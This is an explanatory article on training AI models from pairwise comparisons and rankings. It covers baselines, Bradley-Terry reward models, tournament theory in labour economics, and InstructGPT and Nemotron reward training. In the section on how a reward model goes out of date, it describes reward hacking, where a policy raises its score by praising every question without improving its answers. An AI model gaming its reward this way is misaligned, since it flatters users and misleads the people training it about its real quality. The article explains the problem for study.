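# Training AI models by ranking or comparing the outputs of several instances

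## How a comparison between two outputs trains a model

Developers often train AI models by having a person or a program look at two or more outputs for the same task and decide which is better. Training then makes outputs like the winner more likely and outputs like the loser less likely. The outputs may come from several runs of one model or from different models. A judgment of which of two outputs is better is called a pairwise comparison. The alternative is a pointwise score, a number that the judge gives to one output on its own.

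In February 2025, Lambert gave two chat models the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" (*Lecture 8*). One poem is in neat rhymed couplets and describes a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other rhymes more loosely and includes a joke about three-second memories. No answer key exists for such a task, so somebody has to choose the better poem. Suppose a single model in training wrote both, and a reader prefers the first.

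The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. An output drawn from that distribution is a sample, and the samples compared on the same prompt form a group, here of two. The reader who compares them is the judge, though another model can also fill that role. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, a program called a verifier can replace the judge by marking each output right or wrong.

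To turn the choice into training, give the winning poem a reward of 1 and the losing poem 0, then subtract the average of the two. That leaves +½ for the rhymed poem and −½ for the other. These signed weights are the advantages, and the policy-gradient update uses them like this:

change in weights ∝ average over the group of (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make y more likely. R is the reward and b is the amount subtracted from it. A positive advantage, R − b, moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage.

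In a toy version, the model can write only these two poems, at even odds. Each poem has one adjustable number, and the odds equal the exponential of the difference between the numbers. One update with a step size of 1 adds ¼ to the rhymed poem's number and subtracts ¼ from the other's, which raises the rhymed poem's probability from 50% to about 62%. A real model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a poem's log-probability is the sum over its tokens. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods give every token the same advantage. A weak line in the winning poem therefore becomes more likely along with the good ones.

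### Why subtract a baseline

The amount b is called the baseline, and subtracting it from the reward does not change the expected direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so a change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. Therefore ∇ log π averages to zero over outputs that the policy itself produces, and so does b times ∇ log π. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state that for this to hold, b must be independent, given the prompt, of the particular output whose reward it reduces, though it may depend on the other samples in the group.

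Strictly, the baseline for each poem should therefore be the other poem's reward, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The group average, which gave +½ and −½, breaks the condition because it includes each poem's own reward. This is harmless because it only multiplies the strict advantages by a constant, (G − 1)/G for a group of G samples, or one half here, and a larger step size makes up for it.

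The baseline does change the variance of the updates. Suppose the rewards were 101 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, and training drew one poem at a time in the toy model. Without a baseline, the rhymed poem's number would change by +50.5 whenever that poem was drawn and by −50 whenever the other was. These changes average +0.25, but it would take a great many draws for that average to show. With a baseline of 100.5, the number would change by +0.25 on every draw.

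In practice, the samples often come from a slightly older or numerically different copy of the policy. Engineers correct for this by reweighting each sample with a ratio of probabilities, which they usually cap. Han and Hu show, however, that with the cap in place, adding a constant to every reward does shift the expected update. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also summarises some recent theory that treats the baseline mainly as a control on how aggressively training changes the policy, with variance as a side issue.

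*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that taking the baseline from the same prompt also cancels out the prompt's difficulty, which is the same for every sample in the group. A separate model that predicts the expected reward has to estimate that difficulty and can get it wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard training method, is based on this idea.

### What "several instances" can mean

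An instance is one running copy of a model. Papers on comparison-based training use "several instances" in four different senses, and the sense determines what an output's win in a comparison is evidence of.

The winning and losing goldfish poems are samples from the same weights. They differ only because of random token sampling, so the comparison isolates what the model did on each attempt.

Copies can also share weights and take different roles. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes self-play in which one policy plays both sides of a game, and a standing instruction tells each copy which player it is. The opponent improves whenever the learner does. Many games favour one side, such as the player who moves first, so each role needs its own baseline. Otherwise, training would credit the policy for the side it was assigned. *CompassPlay* (2026) considers a setting with asymmetrical roles,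 where a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, with or without shared weights. A common reward for the proposer is the share of attempts that fail, provided that at least one succeeds and at least one fails. The proposer's and solver's rewards each depend on what the other does, even though the two are not ranked against each other.

In evolution strategies, the copies have slightly different weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues made 30 copies of a language model at each step and added different random noise to each copy's weights. Every copy always chose its most likely next token, so any difference in reward came from the noise. The team rescaled the 30 rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, multiplied each copy's noise by its rescaled reward, and added the average of the results to the original weights. Other versions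 use ranks instead, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes. The method credits changes in the weights rather than particular outputs, and it needs no gradient calculation through the network. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better of two GRPO runs reached 32.5%. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only one kind of puzzle and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

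Finally, the instances can be different models. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) trains a model by having it compete against selected opponents. Whether it wins then depends on the choice of opponent as well as the quality of its output.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A policy may produce millions of samples in training, and no person can read them all. The usual way out is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judge's choices and then supplies rewards in the judge's place. It needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each output a strength. If two outputs have strengths r and s, then

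P(first beats second) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − s)))

Two outputs of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the stronger output about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training the reward model minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner. The gradient pushing the two scores apart has a size of 0.5 when they are equal and 0.27 when the winner leads by 1, so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence have little further effect.

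Researchers had been training systems on rankings of behaviour for some years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Three processes ran at once. The policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and improved by reinforcement learning on rewards predicted by a reward model. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The system refitted the reward model to all the choices so far. The researchers also assumed that 10% of responses were random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer. The plain Bradley-Terry formula lacks this adjustment.

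With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward function across the simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, results ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning on one driving game to failing to clear the first level of another game. The method also worked on a task for which nobody had written a reward function, teaching a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. However, the researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they gathered them all at the start, a Pong-playing policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

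### What a comparison leaves out

The formula uses only the difference r − s, so adding the same constant to every strength leaves every win probability unchanged, as Lambert notes. Strengths of 1 and 0 fit the judge's choices exactly as well as −99 and −100. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues had to set the average of their predicted rewards to zero. Comparing two unreadable goldfish poems would yield a winner and a loser just as comparing two good ones does, and further comparisons between bad poems would never show that all of them are bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on whether it predicts fresh choices and on how models behave after training with it, and warns against reading its raw score as a measure of quality.

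This gap matters when a system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. On hard prompts, even that answer may be unacceptable. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They let annotators reject every answer and set the score for that option at zero, so a positive score means that an answer is acceptable. A system that used this threshold cut the failures by 70%.

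Garg and colleagues describe the same problem inside the policy update. Suppose a judge grades answers from −2 to 2, with negative grades for wrong ones, and a group of four wrong answers gets −1, −2, −2 and −2. The baseline is their average, −1.75, so the least bad answer has an advantage of +0.75 and training makes a wrong answer more likely. They prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below the grade of a minimally correct answer. With a floor of 0, all four advantages are negative. This problem does not arise with a verifier that returns only right or wrong, because four wrong answers tie and every advantage is zero.

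Comparisons are useful mostly because judges often lack an absolute scale. Few readers could say what separates a 6 from a 7 for a goldfish poem, or apply that standard consistently to several hundred poems, but most can say which of two they like better. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for asking for comparisons, and *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports the same pattern among experts who judged paintings. Judge models have a related weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), pointwise scores from one judge model tied on 67% of pairs.

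A comparison records which output is better but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of one model that removes a dangerous error from a piece of medical advice and another that improves the spelling and style of two other answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the medical fix might be worth 100 units and each of the other improvements 0.2. The paper proves that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. More comparisons cannot remove this limitation, though the result covers the worst case and does not show that such training usually picks badly.

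In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can recover how much better one output is than another from win rates, the share of comparisons that each output wins. This requires many judgments of the same pair, but preference datasets typically hold just one. It also requires judges who sometimes disagree. A difference of 5 in strength gives a win rate of 99.3% and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%, and telling those apart takes several hundred comparisons of the same pair. An answer with a glaring spelling mistake and an answer with a lethal dosage would both lose almost every comparison with a sound answer. Judges also pick winners when they see almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, yet it still picked winners when asked to choose.

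Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer in a pair with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and labelers said that each took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. The test favoured the first model because it measured how well each model predicted the quantity the first was trained on, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the gap should have been small if the choices had already shown how strongly labelers preferred the better answer.

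## The economic model of workers paid by rank

Employers use rankings to motivate people. One vice-president is promoted over the others, or a sales bonus may go to whoever sold the most, however narrow the lead. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) modeled how such prizes affect effort. They found that fixed prizes can draw the same effort from workers as payment for each unit produced, even though the prizes don't depend on the margin of victory. Economists call the field that grew from their model tournament theory.

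### Effort, luck and the gap between prizes

Two workers, j and k, each choose how much effort to make. Lazear and Rosen had in mind the skill that a worker builds up early in a career, but the algebra also fits a single task. Worker j's output is

q_j = e_j + ε_j

where e_j is effort and ε_j is luck, a random amount that averages zero. The employer sees the output but cannot tell how much of it came from effort. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives the smaller prize W₂. Effort has a cost C(e), and each extra unit costs more than the one before.

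Worker j wins if the lead in effort, e_j − e_k, is greater than the rival's advantage in luck, ε_k − ε_j. Let G(x) be the probability that this luck difference is below x, and g(x) its density, which measures how likely it is to fall close to x. Worker j's expected payoff is then

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(e_j − e_k) − C(e_j)

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate g(e_j − e_k) and raises the cost at the rate C′(e_j), the marginal cost. The worker keeps adding effort until the gain and the cost balance. The rival has the same costs and makes the same calculation, so in equilibrium both choose the same effort and the lead is zero:

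C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The marginal cost of effort equals the prize gap times the density of the luck difference at zero. That density is high when near-ties are common, and a little extra effort then often decides who wins. Adding $1,000 to both prizes would attract more people to the contest but would not make them work harder, because the gap stays the same. Both workers make the same effort, so luck decides the winner and each wins half the time.

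Suppose that effort costs e²/2 dollars, so that its marginal cost is e, and that luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The luck difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, and its density at zero is 1/(2σ√π). The condition becomes

e = (W₁ − W₂) / (2σ√π)

If the standard deviation of luck (σ) is 4 units and the prizes are $171 and $29, each worker chooses an effort of 10. If σ doubles to 8, effort falls to 5, because each unit of effort has half as much effect on the chance of winning. To bring effort back to 10, the employer would have to double the prize gap from $142 to $284.

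If each unit of output sells for $10, the efficient effort is 10, because the last unit of effort then costs the worker $10 and produces $10 of output. A piece rate of $10 per unit leads to the same choice. Lazear and Rosen show that competition between firms leads them to set the prize gap that produces this effort. A firm with a wider gap would get more output, but the extra effort would cost its workers more than the extra output was worth, so a rival could hire them away with a narrower gap. Competition also drives profits to zero, so the prizes add up to the $200 that the two workers are expected to produce, and each worker in effect earns $100 and bets $71 of it on a fair gamble.

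Lazear and Rosen used this result to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, which a sudden gain in skill cannot explain. In their account, the president's salary is a prize that gives everyone at lower levels a reason to work.

The model fails if luck matters too little. With σ at 1, the formula gives prizes of only $118 and $82. A worker who matches a rival's effort of 10 wins $100 on average and bears a cost of $50, which leaves $50. A worker who makes no effort will almost certainly lose but collects $82 at no cost, so working hard is no longer the best response to a hard-working rival. Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests are feasible "only when chance is a significant factor".

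Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, examined the extreme case in which luck plays no part. Any contestant could then win by doing slightly more than the others, so no fixed level of effort is stable and contestants have to vary their effort unpredictably. In an example where the best possible arrangement gives each worker a payoff of 0.5, the best contest of this kind gives 0.44 with two contestants but only 0.03 with ten, because competition in the larger group uses up almost all of the gain.

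### A laboratory test

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, tested the theory on 225 economics students at New York University. Each student chose an effort level from 0 to 100, using a table that showed the cost of each level. Luck was a random amount added to each student's effort, drawn uniformly from a range 80 units wide. The student with the higher total received the larger payment. If luck is uniform between −a and a, and effort e costs e²/c, Lazear and Rosen's condition gives a predicted effort of (W₁ − W₂)c/(4a).

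Nine of the ten experiments ran for 12 rounds and one for 25, and the analysis used the final round. When the competing students had equal costs, their average effort was close to the predicted level. It hardly changed when the researchers altered the prizes and other settings without changing the predicted effort, or when they varied the information students received about outputs and ranks. A piece rate designed to produce the same effort did so on average.

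Individual students were much less predictable. The variance of effort under the piece rate was less than a third of that in any tournament. Giving students more information did not significantly reduce the variance, but guessing what an opponent might do seems to have contributed to it. A piece-rate worker only has to find the best point in a cost table, whereas a contestant also has to predict what another person will do.

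In *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, a set of slides about the experiment, Preuß, Schweda and Worch object that the groups were small and that the researchers did not report checking whether students understood the rules. The students also chose a number and paid for it rather than doing actual work, so the experiment is better evidence about how people play the game than about how hard prizes make them work.

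### When ranking beats paying for output

So far the workers have cared only about their average payoff. Most people also dislike risk, so it matters how much of their pay depends on things they cannot control.

If a recession lowers the sales of two salespeople in the same region by the same amount, both lose income under a piece rate, but their ranking is unchanged, so prizes protect them from this common shock. However, ranking also makes each person's pay depend on the other's luck. In Lazear and Rosen's comparison, if each person's own luck has a variance of σ² and the common shock has a variance of σ_c², the variance of the noise is σ² + σ_c² in a piece rate and 2σ² in a ranking. With a standard deviation of 4 for individual luck and 6 for the common shock, the variances are 52 for the piece rate and 32 for the ranking. If the common shock has a standard deviation of only 2, they are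 20 and 32, and the piece rate is less noisy.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved more general results for any number of identical workers who dislike risk. If there is no common shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament. The employer can replace a tournament with a contract that sets a fixed wage for each level of output, chosen to satisfy the worker as much as that output would have on average in the tournament. Workers then have the same reason to work hard, but their pay no longer depends on their rivals' luck. Since they bear less risk, the employer can pay them less.

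If the common shock is large enough, a tournament is better for the employer than individual contracts. Individual output is then such a poor measure of effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage with no incentive, while the shock has no effect on the tournament. The employer does not need to know how large the shocks tend to be. For a shock of any given size, the tournament is also better if there are enough workers, because a worker's rank in a large group is a very accurate guide to that worker's output with the shock removed. The employer then does almost as well as if the shock were directly visible.

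In Green and Stokey's model, a common shock adds the same amount to everyone's output. In Nalebuff and Stiglitz's model, the shock instead changes how much each unit of effort produces, and workers see it before choosing their effort. In good conditions, extra effort does more to improve a worker's rank, so everyone works harder for the same prizes. Effort adjusts less under a piece rate and can fall when conditions improve. Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare the flexibility of rank-based pay to grading students by percentile, which works for an exam of unknown difficulty when a fixed pass mark might not.

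Ranking still wastes information because it ignores how far apart the outputs are. An employer who can measure output could keep that information, and still remove most of the common shock, by paying each worker according to how far their output is above or below the group average. The practical reason to use ranks is often that they are easier to observe. Lazear and Rosen point out that firms usually pay salespeople by the amount they sell, which is easy to count, while executives compete for promotion because their individual contributions are hard to measure.

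The design of the prizes also affects how hard people work. In a contest between 100 equal workers for a single prize, someone who stops trying gives up only a 1% chance of winning. Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that penalizing the worker who comes last motivates a large group better, because anyone who stops trying is likely to come last. They also found that an employer can usually improve a two-person contest by requiring a minimum lead to win and treating anything closer as a tie. A small required lead reduces the workers' risk and barely weakens their incentive.

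### Contestants of unequal ability

When one worker is stronger, the incentive to work depends on the probability density of the luck difference at the gap between their expected outputs. This density falls as the gap grows, because large differences in luck are less common than small ones. The stronger worker will probably win without much effort and the weaker one will probably lose even with a lot, so both work less. In the example above, with a luck standard deviation of 8 and a prize gap of $284, equal workers choose an effort of 10. If one of them has a head start of 11.3 units, or one standard deviation of the luck difference, both reduce their effort to about 6. If the head start is twice as large, both reduce it to about 1.4.

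An employer can restore the incentive with a handicap. Subtracting the full difference in expected output from the stronger worker's result makes the contest even again. But Lazear and Rosen calculated that a competitive labour market would settle on a handicap of about half that difference, at least when the difference is small. Stronger workers produce more for the firm, and with a full handicap they would do better competing only against each other. A somewhat wider prize gap makes up for the remaining imbalance.

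This remedy requires everyone to know who is stronger. If only the workers know, the weaker ones have a reason to enter contests meant for the strong, where the rewards are better. Firms cannot sort workers efficiently with prizes alone, so they need credentials or records of past performance to decide who may compete.

Schotter and Weigelt (1992), in *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws and Affirmative Action*, tested rules that favour disadvantaged contestants. The rules significantly increased effort and the employer's profits when the disadvantage was severe, which fits the theory, but reduced both when it was slight.

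Bull and colleagues also ran a contest in which one student faced higher costs. The theory predicted that this student would make half as much effort as the opponent, and that both would try less hard than in an even contest. Both tried much harder than predicted. At least in this experiment, people at a disadvantage did not give up as readily as the model predicts.

*Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) tested the model outside the laboratory by comparing professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport for most of the years from 1999 to 2006. When Woods played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* adds that the effect was strongest among top-ranked players, who were competing with Woods for the largest prizes.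 Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million over those years if the others had played as well as usual, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011).

A later reanalysis attributes this result to the study's design and finds no superstar effect once the design is corrected. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo had already used the tour's nearly random pairings to look for an effect of playing alongside Woods, and found none. Their test is less direct, since players in other pairs were also competing with Woods for the prize money. Hill found that sprinters ran faster in 100-metre races that included Usain Bolt. The claim that people try less hard against a much stronger rival therefore has weaker support than the predictions about equal contestants.

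### Sabotage, collusion and risky strategies

A contestant can also win by making the rival do worse. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so reducing the rival's output by one unit helps as much as producing one more. If sabotage is possible, a contestant will do it until its marginal cost also equals (W₁ − W₂) × g(0). A wider prize gap encourages both work and sabotage, so the employer pays for effort that may reduce total output. Even without sabotage, contestants have no reason to share useful information. Nalebuff and Stiglitz note that under a piece rate, by contrast, two workers can help each other and both earn more.

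Harbring and Irlenbusch tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2011, in which participants could make an effort and also damage their rivals' output. Both effort and sabotage increased with the prize gap. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", which suggests that people consider more than what it costs them to harm a rival.

Contestants could instead agree to make no effort. In the example with prizes of $171 and $29, two hard-working rivals each expect $100 and bear a cost of $50. If neither worked, each would still win half the time and expect $100, at no cost. The employer would pay $200 for no expected output. Such a deal is fragile because each worker could improve their odds of winning with a small secret effort. Sharing the prize money equally would remove that temptation and any other reason to work. Lazear and Rosen assume that workers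 do not collude.

They also assume that workers cannot choose how much luck affects their output. In many jobs they can, as when a fund manager picks a safe or a risky portfolio. Someone who is behind has a reason to gamble, since falling further behind doesn't lower their pay. Equal contestants can also gain from risk. When the standard deviation of luck rises from 4 to 8 in the example, each still wins half the time, but effort falls from 10 to 5 and its cost falls from $50 to $12.50. Hvide showed in 2002 that when contestants can freely add risk, average performance is low and results vary widely.

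Employers can sometimes benefit when contests encourage risk-taking. Nalebuff and Stiglitz argue that cautious people may avoid risky methods that would be more profitable on average, and that a contest can overcome their caution. They give the example of patents, where a large prize for the winner encourages research that might fail but could lead to a discovery much sooner.

### What the model assumes about a contestant

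Lazear and Rosen's basic model depends on these assumptions:

- The contestant wants the prize money and dislikes effort, and has no other stake in the result. Real contestants often enjoy winning for its own sake. In one laboratory contest, more than 40% of participants paid for a chance to win a prize of zero.
- The contestant cares about the average payoff and is indifferent to risk. Lazear and Rosen drop this assumption in a later part of the paper.
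- Before choosing an effort level, the contestant knows the prizes, the rules, the cost of effort and how luck is distributed.
- Effort is a deliberate choice, made once and in advance, so nobody eases off after taking a lead.
- The contestant expects the rival to make the same kind of calculation, and treats the rival's effort as fixed when choosing a best response.
- The contestant can change only their own average output. Sabotage, help and a choice between safe and risky methods are all unavailable.
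- Contestants do not communicate or make agreements with each other.
- The contestant is free to stay out, and enters only if the expected prize is worth the effort.

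## Rankings turned into a reward model, from InstructGPT to Nemotron

In March 2022, some months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a family of language models trained with human rankings. People ranked a limited number of outputs, and a reward model trained on those rankings then scored everything the models wrote in training, so people did not have to compare every output. Several recent models still use this method, but the reward model is now a language model that reads two answers and reasons about them before judging them.

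### From a ranking to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of internet text. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often ignored what users asked for. The team hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The labelers then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.

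Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. A labeler who ranks four goldfish poems in the order A, B, C, D has decided six pairs: A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 when K is nine. These 36 pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgments, because some of them follow from others. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, and picking one gives about as much information as 18 yes-or-no answers.

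At first, the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the overlap between pairs made the reward model overfit in a single pass. It learned its training pairs too closely and predicted new ones badly. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data updated the model on the same text eight times. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one pass because of the risk of overfitting.

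Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The reward model scores each output once, and one update uses every pair:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r(x, y) is the score for output y on prompt x, y_w is the output the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward model gives poems A to D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The scores then differ by 1 in three pairs, by 2 in two pairs and by 3 in one, and the loss is 0.21. Swapping the scores of B and C raises the loss to 0.37, and giving all four poems the same score raises it to 0.69.

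Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight. Without that step, a ranking of nine outputs would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The method also saves computation, since the model processes each of the nine outputs once instead of once for every pair. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a great deal.

The reward model is a copy of the supervised model, which was trained on the example answers. Its last layer, which chooses the next token, is replaced by one that produces a single number. The team used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. Like Christiano and colleagues, they had to fix a zero point for the scores, and they set it at the average score of the labelers' own example answers.

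### Training the policy on the score

Labelers made no new rankings in the next stage, and their earlier ones affected training only through the reward model. The policy, which began as the supervised model, wrote answers to a third set of about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer on its own, so the answers no longer competed with one another. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, then made high-scoring answers more likely.

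The team also subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

π₀ is the supervised model and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer costs more as the policy makes it more likely than it was under the supervised model. On average the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

β determines how strongly readers' preferences affect the finished policy. If training reached its exact optimum, the policy's odds of giving one answer over another would be the supervised model's odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). In the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r₁ − r₂) is also the odds that the first answer wins a comparison. Suppose readers prefer the rhymed goldfish poem three times out of four, or odds of 3 to 1. With β at 1, training triples the odds that the policy writes the rhymed poem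 rather than the other. With β at ½ the odds rise ninefold, and with β at 0.1 they rise about 59,000-fold, so a small β can make the policy almost always write what readers only mildly prefer.

This training made the model worse on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered much of the lost performance by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text. The models known as InstructGPT include this step.

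### How often people agreed, and what they preferred

The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. To test how much the reward model depended on particular labelers, the team divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and of labelers in the fifth 69.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler's choice would have, compared with 50% for guessing.

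Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model of 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model, which had learned from the example answers alone, is a better test of what the rankings contributed. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of those comparisons.

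Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, so the test may have favoured InstructGPT. However, the results hardly changed when the prompts had been written for GPT-3, or when the judges were labelers who had produced no training data. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

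When labeling training data, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### How a reward model goes out of date

Once the labelers had finished, scoring a new output took only one run of a 6-billion-parameter network. However, the scores become less reliable as training goes on. Most of the outputs the labelers ranked came from the supervised model, with some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of answers that nobody ranked, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Its errors do not average out, because training favors high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. For example, if good answers in the ranked set often opened with a compliment, the reward model might learn to give compliments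 high scores. The policy could then raise its score by praising every question, without improving its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

The penalty in InstructGPT's training reduces the problem by keeping the policy close to the model whose outputs people ranked, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. Another remedy is to rank outputs from the newest policy, retrain the reward model and repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop as an option, and Christiano and colleagues had already used it.

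*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how large the decline can be. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict was used to train a policy of the same size. The researchers tracked the policy with a separate reference rating on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The policy's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, so the policy at its peak would be expected to win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge, which had received no special training, was slightly ahead at 542.

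### A judge that reads two answers at once

InstructGPT's reward model took one output at a time and returned only a number. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before judging the output. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model with 30 billion parameters, cites several studies in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry reward models did.

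Nvidia built the judge from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, almost eight times as many as the policy. The judge reads the conversation and two answers, and describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

The judge learned this task by reinforcement learning on pairs that already had human scores. Its reward was

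R = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking score|

If people gave two answers a 4 and a 2, with a ranking score of 2, and the judge gave them a 4 and a 3, with a ranking score of 3, its reward would be −2. Nvidia included every pair in both orders so that the judge would not learn to favour whichever answer came first.

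To train the policy, Nvidia drew 16 samples for each prompt, arranged them in a ring and compared each one only with the next. This took 16 judgments per prompt, or 2,048 for each training step of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 per prompt, or 15,360 per step. Each sample appeared in two comparisons, once as the first answer and once as the second, which offset some of the judge's remaining bias towards one position. The sample's base reward was the average of its helpfulness scores from the two comparisons.

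The ranking score matters only when the judge gives both answers the same helpfulness score. Nvidia then adds 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. If both answers score 4 and the ranking score is 2, they end up with 5.5 and 2.5. With whole-number ranking scores, the adjustment always separates tied answers by at least one point. This gives training a difference to use, but it can also turn a nearly arbitrary choice into a substantial gap in reward.

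Helpfulness scores make a ring of only two matches per sample more workable. If the reward were the number of wins, an average sample between two poor ones would get the maximum, and a good sample between two excellent ones would get nothing. The 1-to-5 scale limits this effect because an average answer can beat a poor one and still score only 3. The second answer serves mainly as a reference for grading the first. GRPO then compares the averaged rewards of all 16 samples with one another.

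*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of judge but compared all 120 pairs to get a better training signal. It combined the scores as before, so each sample's reward was based on 15 comparisons instead of two, and the method needed 7.5 times as many judgments. It removed the KL penalty from the stages with checkable answers but kept a small one in this stage to protect the model's other abilities.

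Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 83.5 on ArenaHard v2, a test of open-ended answers that relies on a judge model, while Nemotron 3 Nano scored 67.7. Both started from the same pretrained model but differed in their training data and most later stages, so the gap does not show that comparing all pairs is better than comparing neighbours in a ring.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates the effect of training with the judge more clearly. From a common starting point, 100 steps of this training raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 81.7 and the creative writing score from 40.6 to 68.6. After 160 steps, the creative writing score had reached 71.2, but the hard-prompt score had fallen slightly to 80.7.

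The team obtained similar or better scores, 85.5 and 71.0, in only 52 steps of distillation, which trains a policy to match the token probabilities of stronger models called teachers. A teacher gives a separate signal for every token, rather than one reward for the whole answer as the judge does. Distillation still depended on the judge, because one of the teachers had been trained with human-preference rewards.

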